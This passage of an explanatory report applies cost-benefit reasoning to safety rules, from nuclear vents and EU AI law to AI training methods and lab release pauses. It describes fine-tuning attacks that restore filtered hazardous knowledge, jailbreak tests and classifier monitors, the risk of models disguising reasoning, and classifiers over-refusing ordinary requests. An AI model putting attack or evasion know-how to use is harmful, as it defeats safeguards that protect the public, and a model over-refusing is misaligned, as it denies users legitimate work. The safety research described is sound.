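The staff give the filtered vent's total as −14,778, apparently because of an addition error. Both options fail the total test. The stronger vent costs 2.6 times its benefit, and the filtered vent costs 12 times its benefit.

The value of a life has surprisingly little to do with this result. With the Department of Transportation's current figure of $14.2 million, a person-rem would be worth about $10,400 instead of $2,000, but the benefit of the filtered vent would still be only about $2.6 million. The frequency of accidents matters much more, so the staff also tried a figure ten times as high, and then doubled the value of a person-rem as well. The last column of this table subtracts the second from the third:

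| Net benefit per reactor, in millions of dollars | Stronger vent | Filtered vent | Gain from adding the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | −1.25 | −14.79 | −13.54 |
| Ten times as many accidents | 5.74 | −2.74 | −8.48 |
| The same, with radiation valued at double | 7.35 | 0.35 | −7.00 |

The staff concluded that revised assumptions could make the options at least marginally cost-effective. In the last row, the filtered vent beats doing nothing by $350,000, so it passes the total test. But the commissioners could also choose the stronger vent without a filter. The filtered vent fails the incremental test against that option, because adding the filter brings $7.1 million in benefit for $14.1 million in cost.

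A more pessimistic simulation provided a better argument for the filter. The figures in both tables assume that water pools and sprays inside the plant would trap much of the radioactive material before it reached the vent. The simulation gave them little credit for this, and the accident did $33 billion of economic damage. Preventing that damage is worth $11.6 million a reactor even at the ordinary accident frequency, and the radiation avoided is worth another $2.8 million. Together these just exceed the filter's extra cost. The case therefore depended heavily on how well the pools and sprays would work, which the staff considered very uncertain. It also depended on the $15 million cost estimate, and some of the people the staff consulted expected a filtered vent to cost two or three times as much.

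The staff also used a break-even calculation, which finds how large an unknown benefit would have to be to justify the cost. At the ordinary accident frequency, a filtered vent pays for itself if it prevents about $46 billion in losses per accident, roughly the staff's estimate of the cost of Hurricane Andrew in 1992. At ten times the frequency, $4.6 billion is enough. The calculation doesn't settle whether to require vents, but it gives the commissioners a specific figure to debate.

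### What the unquantified factors did

The staff recommended the filter anyway, based on eleven factors they couldn't quantify. One was that the containments were a known weak point. In an earlier study of one plant, the containment had about a 75 percent chance of failing if the core melted. A filter could also reduce the need for evacuations, and most countries with reactors of this kind had fitted filters or planned to. Some factors counted against the filter. The NRC's existing policy on severe accidents fitted best with doing nothing more, and new vents for one type of reactor might lead to inconsistent treatment of the others.

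Some of these qualitative factors overlap with the numbers. The staff acknowledged that they could be seen as changing the frequency of accidents or the size of a release. For example, the possibility of an accident striking several reactors at once is a reason to use a higher frequency or a larger loss. If an analyst has already moved to the second row of the table for that reason, adding multi-reactor accidents as a qualitative factor counts them twice.

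In March 2013 the commissioners ordered the stronger vents and sent the filters to a slower process. Macfarlane (2013), who chaired the commission, told members of Congress that a final rule on filtering was due within four years. *NRC Commissioners Vote Down Their Staff Recommendation*, by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, says she was the only one of the five commissioners who wanted to order filters immediately. No filtering rule followed, and in August 2015 the commission told its staff to stop working on one (*Hardened Vents and Filtration*, 2017). The vote was 3 to 1, according to the office of Senator Markey (2015), who had pressed for filters and criticised the decision.

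The vent that the commissioners did order had also failed the cost-benefit test on the best estimate. In effect, they let unquantified factors justify a cost 2.6 times the benefit, but not one 12 times the benefit. They never stated the limit, so an operator facing the next proposal couldn't have worked it out in advance.

### Gross disproportion in Britain

British law is more open about letting costs exceed benefits. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and regulators usually describe the goal as a risk that is as low as reasonably practicable. The meaning comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it, and may refuse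 a measure only if there is a gross disproportion between them. If m is the factor at which disproportion becomes gross, the employer may refuse a measure only when

C > m × B

Hand had used m = 1 two years earlier. The British courts never fixed a value for m. In its guidance, the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, refers to evidence from the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant. That evidence suggested values of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public.

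The same regulator gives the example of a chemical plant with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. Eliminating that risk over 25 years is worth about £9,300. Because the accident would be severe, the regulator multiplies this by 10 and concludes that it might be reasonable to spend up to about £93,000. A £50,000 safety system would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the plant would probably have to install it.

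On the NRC's best estimates, any factor above 2.6 would require the stronger vent. Adding a filter costs 25 times its extra benefit, so even a factor of 10 wouldn't require one. Applied as pure arithmetic, the British rule would therefore have led to the commissioners' choice. But a British inspector would usually start by asking what good practice is, and would have counted it heavily in favour of filters that most other countries with such reactors had chosen them.

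A factor above 1 can also lengthen the time a developer should hold an AI release. In the earlier choice between a 3-month and a 12-month hold, the extra nine months cost 8 for a gain of 5, so they failed the incremental test. With a factor of 2, the gain counts as 10, which exceeds the cost, so the developer has to wait the full year.

It isn't obvious that the factor should be greater than 1. If every harm is already counted at its proper value, a factor of 2 means spending up to £2 to prevent £1 of harm, and the same money might do more good elsewhere. The factor is easier to defend as a correction for biased estimates. A company that wants to avoid a measure usually knows more than the regulator about what the measure would cost, and has a reason to exaggerate it. Harms that nobody can price also tend to be left out of the total. But a single factor is a crude correction, because it gives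 the same boost to a measure with no hidden benefits as to one with many. If an analyst can estimate the missing harm even roughly, it seems better to add it to the benefits, B.

### The options for the EU's AI Act

The European Commission had much less to work with in 2021, when it published an impact assessment for what became the AI Act. It compared five policies as wholes:

- a voluntary label for trustworthy AI
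- separate rules for each sector
- binding requirements for high-risk AI only
- the same requirements, with voluntary codes of conduct for other AI
- binding requirements for all AI

The Commission chose the fourth option. For a high-risk system worth around €170,000, it expected the supplier to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having the system checked. It expected organisations using such systems to spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. It estimated total compliance costs of €100 million to €500 million by 2025, assuming that 5 to 15 percent of AI applications were high-risk.

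The assessment put no monetary value on safer products and better protection of fundamental rights, the main reasons for the law. It instead judged how effective, efficient and coherent each policy would be. Costs alone can't show that any of the five policies passes the total test, but they do help with one incremental comparison. Moving from the fourth policy to the fifth would extend the binding requirements to the other 85 to 95 percent of applications, where the Commission saw the least risk.

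Even the costs were disputed. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (Mueller, 2021) estimated €31 billion over five years, partly by adding a 17 percent surcharge to spending on AI. Researchers at CEPS, a think tank that had worked on the Commission's cost study, replied that the 17 percent was for a company that did none of the required work already, and that most AI wouldn't be high-risk. As with Dupuit's canal, the rule's cost should be measured against what companies would have done without it.

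The assessment contains little about frontier models. Its 2021 figures don't cover the duties for general-purpose models, because legislators added those duties during the negotiations that followed.

The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2026, or from August 2, 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The amendments also ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from December 2026. The delay saves companies money for 12 to 16 months but gives up whatever protection the rules would have brought in that time. One argument for it was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready, which is a good argument if the standards arrive during the delay and make compliance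 cheaper or more effective. If they don't, the EU will face the same choice in 2027, with more AI in use.

### Precaution and catastrophic AI risk

Some lawyers think that a missing probability shouldn't delay regulation. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious harm, especially irreversible harm. Experts haven't agreed on a figure for the risk from AI, but they generally accept that it isn't zero, and Druzin and colleagues think that this is enough to require action, given what is at stake.

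The precautionary principle may be enough to establish a duty to act, but it doesn't tell a state whether to pay for more safety research or to forbid training large models. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, points out that the principle has more than twenty definitions, which differ greatly in what they demand. The weak form, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, only forbids using uncertainty as an excuse to postpone "cost-effective measures". A stronger form, which a group of scientists and activists signed in 1998, leaves out costs and requires whoever proposes an activity to prove that it is safe. The strongest form forbids the activity until science shows that the damage will not occur.

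The weak form is compatible with everything in this section. Cost-benefit analysis has never required certainty. The NRC's staff, for example, valued an accident that they expected once in 50,000 years. Kaivanto takes "cost-effective" to mean having a positive net benefit and notes that the analyst has to name a specific measure, because the cost of a mistaken intervention depends on the intervention.

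The strongest form of the precautionary principle can't be reconciled with cost-benefit analysis, because it gives one kind of harm a weight that no benefit can offset, however unlikely the harm is. Someone might reasonably give extinction that weight, but refusing a technology can be dangerous too. In Jones's model AI might halve the death rate, and Gan and Bostrom both consider what could go wrong during a delay. If a delay also carries some small risk of extinction, the strongest form forbids both going ahead and waiting. Cass Sunstein made this objection to precaution in general in *Laws of Fear* (2005). The opposite view, which Kaivanto quotes from a Washington think tank, is that "speculative concerns" shouldn't hold back the "concrete benefits" of AI. That view is also incompatible with cost-benefit analysis, because it rules out weighing a risk until it has done some harm.

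Kaivanto's own proposal compares the expected cost of blocking a safe innovation with the expected cost of allowing a dangerous one. In the release example from earlier, these are 0.8 × 10 = 8 and 0.2 × 30 = 6. If the regulator has no way to tell a safe model from a dangerous one, this comparison is the same as the total test, and the regulator should allow the release because 8 is more than 6.

Now suppose a test exists, and the scores of safe and dangerous models form two bell curves one standard deviation apart. With the best cutoff, the regulator would allow about 78 percent of safe models and stop about 58 percent of dangerous ones, so the result is worth waiting for if the delay costs little. But if a bad model would cause a loss of 3,000 instead of 30, the expected cost of allowing release is 600, and only about one safe model in 15,000 would score well enough to justify release, so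 the regulator might as well refuse without waiting for the test. This kind of precaution follows from ordinary cost-benefit analysis when the possible loss is enormous and the available tests are weak.

The answer still depends on someone's estimate of the two costs. Kaivanto notes that if the public doesn't trust the tests, no middle position is left. People who think the first cost is larger will want to allow the technology, people who think the second is larger will want to stop it, and no test result could change either side's mind. A better test would therefore be worth more than further argument about the principle, if both sides trusted it.

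Kaivanto also recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a system on a limited number of people for a limited time while the regulator watches. This limits the possible loss, which makes it safe to gather evidence before deciding. As with a staged release, that holds only if the harm grows with the number of users.

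## Measured costs and benefits of new training methods and architectures

Researchers can test a new training method by training one model with it and one without it, then comparing the models' costs and capabilities. The NRC's staff couldn't test a reactor with and without a filtered vent, so they had to simulate the difference. AI researchers still have to estimate how much real-world harm a new training method would prevent.

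### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, when it is trained on an enormous amount of text. Developers usually train it to refuse dangerous requests afterwards, but anyone who has the model's weights can undo that with a little more training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing the dangerous text before pretraining works better in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models on 550 billion tokens (pieces of words) each. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

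Their filter looks for 6,178 technical terms from biology and flags any document that contains at least two, which is about 8 percent of the pretraining text. A strict version discards everything it flags. In a looser version, a small classifier reads the flagged documents and puts back those it considers harmless. The table shows how the models did on questions about hazardous biology, where guessing scores about 25 percent, and on four tests of general ability:

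| Filter | Hazardous biology | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Loose throughout | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| Strict, then loose for the last 50 billion tokens | 30.4% | 57.9% |
| Strict throughout | 29.9% | 55.5% |

The loose filter cut the part of the unfiltered model's hazardous score that was above random guessing by more than 60 percent. Replacing it with the strict filter lowers the hazardous score by only another 0.6 points and lowers general ability by nearly 2 points, so the strict filter probably fails the incremental test. The apparent gain in general ability from loose filtering is less convincing, because most of it comes from one test, predicting the last word of a passage, where scores vary erratically from model to model.

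Building and running the looser filter took 0.83 percent as many calculations as training one model. The filtering run also occupied 80 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours, which is about 18 percent of the roughly 15,600 chip-hours needed to train a model. The chips may have been idle for much of that time, since the keyword search runs on ordinary processors. The share should also fall for larger models, because the computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the computation needed for training also depends on the size of the model.

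The main benefit of filtering is that the missing knowledge is hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology with 305 million tokens of relevant papers, and filtering held up against more than ten times as much of this training as earlier defences did. The attack took only 17 hours on two chips, so getting enough computing power wouldn't stop a determined attacker, but collecting the papers might. A similar set of documents and test questions had cost its creators more than $200,000, and real weapons material would be harder to collect.

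Filtering doesn't help if the attacker includes the dangerous text in the prompt. A second technique, circuit breaking, scrambles how the model processes such text, and it blocked this attack. The two are complementary, since further training quickly undoes circuit breaking when it is used alone. Even together, they failed when the attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text.

The result is about knowledge and may not extend to behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested smaller models that another team had trained without toxic text, and found that a few examples drew harmful answers from them much more easily than from unfiltered models. They suspect that a model can be rude or obliging without knowing any particular fact, so removing documents doesn't remove the tendency. A developer that assumed every filter makes a model safer could pay for one that makes it less safe.

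### The same filter before and after the run

A filter's strictness can vary widely. With the most lenient setting of the classifier, O'Brien and colleagues removed less than 1 percent of the pretraining documents. But the developer has to choose the setting before pretraining, and changing it later means training the model again.

If the training run costs 100, the filter costs 0.83. If the filter's benefit is worth 10, a developer that considers it before training should adopt it. A developer that first considers it after training would have to repeat the run, which raises the total cost to 100.83, about 121 times as much. The benefit is still 10, so the filter fails the total test.

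If the developer thinks of it partway through, it has to throw away the part of the run it has already paid for. After a fraction f of the run, adopting the filter costs

0.83 + 100f

which exceeds the benefit of 10 once f is above about 9 percent. In a run that lasts 100 days, the developer has nine days to change its mind. (It could filter only the remaining text, which would be cheaper, but the model would already have read some of the dangerous documents.)

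If cost should be measured in machine time, the filter's cost is 18 instead of 0.83, and the filter fails the test even before the run. It passes if the developer uses the filtered text for two models, because the cost per model is then 9.

Filtering is also hard to reverse. A developer that filters out virology and later wants to sell its model to vaccine researchers has to retrain it or try to teach it the missing material, which the attackers in O'Brien and colleagues' study struggled to do. The option value of waiting favoured holding back a release, but it is of little use here because by the time anyone can test the finished model, filtering would require expensive retraining.

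### Knowledge that can be cut out later

Another approach is to train the model on the dangerous text but confine what it learns from that text to one part of the model. Each training example normally adjusts all the model's parameters, or weights. In gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and others introduced in 2024, examples from the dangerous subject adjust only certain parameters, which the developer sets to zero after training.

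Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested a newer version called selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, the subject of 3.7 percent of the text. They compared masking with a loose filter, which dropped the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

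They measured each loss as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38 percent means the model does only as well on a subject as an ordinary model trained with 38 percent less computing power. Developers can use this measure to put a price on the lost capability.

| Method | Biology | Neighbouring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
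| Selective masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The negative figures arise because the filtered models spent the same computing power on fewer subjects and learned those better. (Shilov and colleagues also give masking's penalty on general knowledge as 6 percent.)

Suppose a tenth of a model's value comes from the neighbouring subjects and the rest from general knowledge. Masking then has an average penalty of about 8 percent, while the loose filter has an average gain of about 8 percent. A developer who chooses masking over the loose filter therefore gives up roughly 16 percent of a training run. In return, the remaining biology falls from what an ordinary model would learn with 5 percent of the computing power to what it would learn with 1 percent. This is worthwhile only if the biology left by the loose filter is dangerous. Masking was no harder to undo than the strict filter, since both models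 recovered the missing biology after 92 million tokens of retraining. The loose filter took almost as many, at 85 million.

The better argument for masking is that it tolerates the mistakes people and programs make when they label text. In a test with a tiny bilingual model, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish but left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. The model read 144 million tokens of this unlabelled text but learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from fewer than 1 million. Training on the labelled examples concentrates Spanish in certain parameters, and the unlabelled examples then mostly adjust those same parameters. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

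Masking could also let a developer restore biology knowledge without retraining, because one training run produces both a complete model and a safer one. If the penalty on general knowledge is 5 and retraining a filtered model costs 100 in the same units, masking is the better choice whenever the chance of wanting the biology back is above 5 percent. But in the version that removed biology best, the complete model had barely learned any, with a penalty of 85 percent before the removal. A gentler version reduced that penalty to 30 percent but made the safer model less safe, because after the removal it kept as much biology as an ordinary model would learn with 12 percent of the computing power.

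The performance penalty of such methods can change quickly. When Shilov and colleagues ran the 2024 form of gradient routing on the same task, the final model performed about as well as the loosely filtered model had after 20 percent of its training. A developer that rightly rejected gradient routing in 2024 because of this penalty would have been right to reconsider it a year later.

### Changing the architecture of a finished model

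Methods like selective masking normally have to start at the beginning of training. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) try to move dangerous knowledge after pretraining. They use mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small networks (experts) and a router that picks a few of them for each token.

The REX method finds the experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for ordinary text, and copies them. It then weakens the originals and continues training. During this training, hazardous text can change only the copies, while ordinary text trains the originals without using the copies. The originals gradually lose their hazardous knowledge because nothing reinforces it. The developer then removes the copies and uses an older unlearning method to clean up the hazardous knowledge that remains.

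On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with about 35 billion parameters, removing the copies lowered the score on hazardous biology by 48.4 points and changed the score on a broad knowledge test by less than 3 points. Jin and colleagues then gave the model 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. Its hazardous-biology score rose from 32.4 to 42.8 percent. With the best of nine rival methods, the score rose from 44.1 to 78.3 percent, close to the original model's 83.2 percent.

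This model is larger and more realistic than those in the other experiments, but it was not fine-tuned to restore the dangerous knowledge, whereas the models in O'Brien and colleagues' attacks were. The REX procedure also keeps the removable experts attached while the developer fine-tunes the model, so that they can absorb hazardous material. It then removes them before release, so people who download the model don't have them. The result therefore seems to be better evidence about the developer's own later training than about what strangers could do with the model.

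If the method holds up, it narrows the cost gap between acting before and after the run, because the developer would pay for the extra training and cleanup instead of a second pretraining run. In the earlier example, where the benefit was 10, acting on a finished model would still be worthwhile as long as the procedure cost less than a tenth of the original run.

### Whether filtering keeps up with larger models

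The largest commercial models are far bigger than any of these. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tests removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. In its largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering made learning the unwanted subject 7,000 times less efficient, and the effect grew with model size. This evidence about scale is encouraging, but it doesn't measure exactly what a developer needs to know.

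That factor is relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. If it also applied to a training run 10,000 times as large as O'Brien and colleagues', the filtered model would have as much knowledge of the unwanted subject as an unfiltered model trained with about 1.4 times the computing power they used. Their unfiltered model already had a fair amount of knowledge about hazardous biology. For filtering to keep a model's knowledge below a fixed level, the factor has to grow as fast as the training runs do.

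Shilov and colleagues are more worried about scale, because frontier models learn efficiently and might pick up a subject from the few documents a filter misses. They cite research finding that the number of poisoned documents needed to influence a model stays roughly constant as models grow. If a filter misses the same share of a larger dataset, more bad documents get through. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether larger models need more extensive filtering. It adds that developers' published model documentation often leaves out how much data they filtered and how much computing power that took. The companies with the most relevant evidence therefore haven't published enough to settle the question.

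How well filtering works depends on the subject as well as the scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. It is also harder to apply where useful and dangerous knowledge are closely mixed, as in cybersecurity, where defenders need to understand attacks.

### Safety training that weakens reasoning

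Computing power makes up almost none of the cost of some methods. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Their main example, the 32-billion-parameter s1.1-32B, gave harmful answers to 60.4 percent of 1,000 harmful questions. They trained it further on two versions of 1,000 refusal examples, one in which the model refuses almost immediately and one in which it reasons at length first. Neither training run took more than 15 minutes on eight chips.

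| Model | Harmful answers | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.8% |
| Reasoning model | 60.4% | 63.4% |
| With reasoned refusals | 30.8% | 56.3% |
| With immediate refusals | 0.8% | 32.5% |

Training the model to refuse immediately eliminated almost all harmful answers on this test, but left it worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. Training it to reason before refusing reduced accuracy much less, but about half of the harmful answers remained.

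These figures allow a real incremental test. Suppose the developer would give up 0.6 points of accuracy to remove one point of harmful answers. Immediate refusals are then worth 35.8 and cost 30.9, so they pass the total test. Reasoned refusals are worth 17.8 and cost 7.1, which leaves a much larger net benefit. Going from reasoned to immediate refusals costs 23.8 points of accuracy for a gain of 18, so that step fails. (The developer could also keep the original model for harmless work and use the safer one only where needed, an example of a concentrated safety cost.)

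The accuracy figures are imprecise because one of the three tests in the average has only 30 questions. Three of those questions account for nearly half the measured loss from reasoned refusals. The other two tests also show a loss, so the loss probably isn't due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

The loss of accuracy also varies between models. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other reasoning models built from the same base and checked their accuracy on one of the tests, a set of graduate-level science questions. Training on reasoned refusals lowered one model's accuracy by 1 point and its share of harmful answers by about 9 points. The other model lost 8 points of accuracy, and its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. They suggest that safety examples do less damage when they resemble the model's own way of reasoning, as the examples came from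 a relative of the model that lost only 1 point.

### Whether the safety tax can be avoided

The researchers who built the dataset of reasoned refusals had earlier reported that it improved performance on some reasoning tests, but Huang and colleagues' results contradict this. The later disagreement is partly about definitions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, and reports that a slight loss remained even after researchers tried to reduce it. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as any drop in reasoning performance, so the tax is zero if performance stays the same or improves. The second definition is more useful to a developer because it requires measuring the tax rather than assuming there is one.

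Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes methods that build better safety examples and others that change the training itself, such as by freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. It also cites a finding that safety examples with shorter reasoning give a better balance. But Huang and colleagues' shortest examples did the most damage, so length alone can't explain the tax. *SAVeR²* aims to make the model safer without weakening its general abilities. It first teaches the model to reason about safety, then picks examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that meet criteria a program can check.

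Model merging, which combines the weights of different models, also helped, according to the survey. A developer can merge the versions of a model from before and after safety training and choose how much of each to include. This gives the developer options between "trained" and "not trained", which had seemed to be the only two.

Safety training of this kind is therefore much less discrete than filtering. The developer can vary the number and style of the examples, test the new model the same day and restore the old weights if it dislikes the results. Marginal analysis is reasonable here as long as the developer also tries settings far from the current one.

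Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, treats safety training this way. In that model, the cost of a company's AI system per unit of output is

a + b/n^β

where n is the number of examples used for safety training, b the size of the losses that training can reduce and β the speed at which it reduces them. Each extra example helps less than the one before, so the marginal rule applies. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that more safety data never makes the model less useful, which developers might achieve by mixing in examples of ordinary tasks. Huang and colleagues' results show how much work that assumption does. A thousand badly chosen examples cut one model's reasoning accuracy almost in half.

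### Safeguards that stay adjustable

A filter on a finished model's conversations is even easier to adjust. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are separate models that monitor users' requests and the main model's replies, and block exchanges that look dangerous. Anthropic reported that the first version, from early 2025, increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent and the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, it reported that a later version refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic and used a fortieth of the computing power of an intermediate design.

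If the classifiers refuse too many harmless requests, the company can adjust the threshold in small steps without retraining the main model, weighing blocked attacks against annoyed customers at each step. Unlike a data filter, though, the classifiers add to the company's costs every time someone uses the model. They also protect only a model that stays on the company's servers, because anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without the classifiers. O'Brien and colleagues expect classifiers to still let some attacks through, so even a company that never publishes its weights might want both classifiers and a data filter.

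Some developers keep a model's written reasoning out of the training reward so that the model has no incentive to disguise it. This rule is discrete in another way, because breaking it even once can make the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence in every later version of the model.

### From test scores to harm prevented

None of these experiments estimates how many disasters a method would prevent. O'Brien and colleagues test models with questions about hazardous biology, but the scores are an imperfect measure of knowledge. On the original set of questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, and three other models all picked the right answer to 32 percent of the questions without seeing the question. O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions, but knowing the right answer is still far from being able to make a weapon. Shilov and colleagues used models too small for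 such tests to be informative, so they measured how well the models predicted the text of biology articles.

A break-even calculation like the NRC staff's can still be useful. Suppose a training run costs $100 million and the catastrophe in question would cost $1 trillion. The table shows how much each method would have to lower the probability of that catastrophe to pay for its computing power, using the measured shares from the small models:

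| Method | Cost | Break-even fall in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Filter before the run | $0.83 million | 1 in 1.2 million |
| Selective masking | $5 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| Filter after the run | $100.83 million | 1 in 9,900 |

The filter costs less than a million dollars, so a developer needs very little evidence to justify adopting it before the run. The table leaves out the loss to people who would have put the missing knowledge to good use. For masking, this loss could easily outweigh the $5 million, given the 38 percent penalty on medicine and related fields.

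Even 1 in 1.2 million could be too much to expect if an equally capable unfiltered model is already free to download, because the filter would then reduce the risk by almost nothing. The filter is worth far more to the developer of the most capable open model, because an attacker who wants that level of ability has no unfiltered alternative.

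## What held-back releases and training pauses show

The experiments in the last section measured what a safety measure costs but not the harm it prevents. Developers have had to make large decisions anyway, and since 2019 OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly held back models or stopped training them. Their announcements contain no cost-benefit calculations, but they give reasons and often describe what the staff did in the meantime, so we can roughly infer which rule each company was following.

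| Developer and date | Step | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | Held back the full GPT-2 | 9 months |
| Anthropic, February to June 2026 | Kept its Mythos models from the public | 4 months |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Froze changes to its training tasks | About a month |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Paused some training of its latest models | 2 weeks, longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Paused its riskier training tasks | Several weeks |
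| OpenAI, September 2026 | Paused training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Postponed training its next model | At least 6 weeks |

### GPT-2 in stages

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it worried that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released two intermediate sizes in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had trained and published their own full-size version with about $50,000 worth of computing power, so the last months of the delay can't have kept the capability from many people.

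A harmless outcome is weak evidence that holding back a model was a mistake. In the earlier release example, the developer was right to wait for a perfect test even though four models in five were safe, so the correct decision would look pointless afterwards four times out of five. GPT-2's staged release now has a poor reputation, and the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) calls the model "quaint, not dangerous" in hindsight and says newer warnings from the same people are hard to take seriously. A more serious objection is that the stages may not have been able to teach OpenAI much, because releasing a small model first only reveals the harms that a small model can do.

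### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to offer it to the public. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic had never before published a model card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) without putting the model on sale. According to the AI vendor WaveSpeed, Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available, but hoped eventually to let customers use models of the same class safely.

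Anthropic instead gave defenders a head start through *Project Glasswing*, which provided the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. This closely resembles the defender-first window in Commey's model, except that Anthropic kept the weights. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. The credits presumably cost Anthropic less than $100 million, since that figure is based on the price it charges customers.

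The hold ended on June 9, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, was available only to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers.

Anthropic's largest loss was probably time. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, quotes him and adds that an unauthorised group gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

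Anthropic said at the launch that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. To estimate the value of the hold, we would need to know how many of them the partners fixed before attackers had a comparable tool, because a vulnerability can be exploited until it is fixed.

### OpenAI's threshold and its August pauses

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

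On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said that its forthcoming model GPT-6 Astra might be Critical. It slowed Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had committed to slowing one of its own models for this reason before.

OpenAI was already dealing with the Hugging Face break-in, which didn't involve Astra. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI first stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI delayed its largest planned run for longer.

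OpenAI could apply and lift this pause in parts. Engineers reviewed each type of work separately and restarted whatever they could secure, giving priority to safety research. Smaller training runs continued while the largest one was on hold. OpenAI could therefore consider whether each run was worth restarting yet, which is close to marginal reasoning.

During the pause, OpenAI isolated its systems more strictly and extended its monitoring. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by whatever it monitors, and this overhead continues after the pause ends. OpenAI says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays" but gives no figure. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing power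 for investigating the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

The largest run restarted on August 28. In *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical but judged its safeguards sufficient for release. It released the model on September 3 but divided the release by task and by user, restricting the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow.

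The restrictions also inconvenience ordinary customers. OpenAI expected its safeguards to cause more friction at first than it wanted and to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. When tested with attempts to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cybersecurity requests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The other 8.5 percent would still have to get past separate filters.

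### Anthropic's pauses during training

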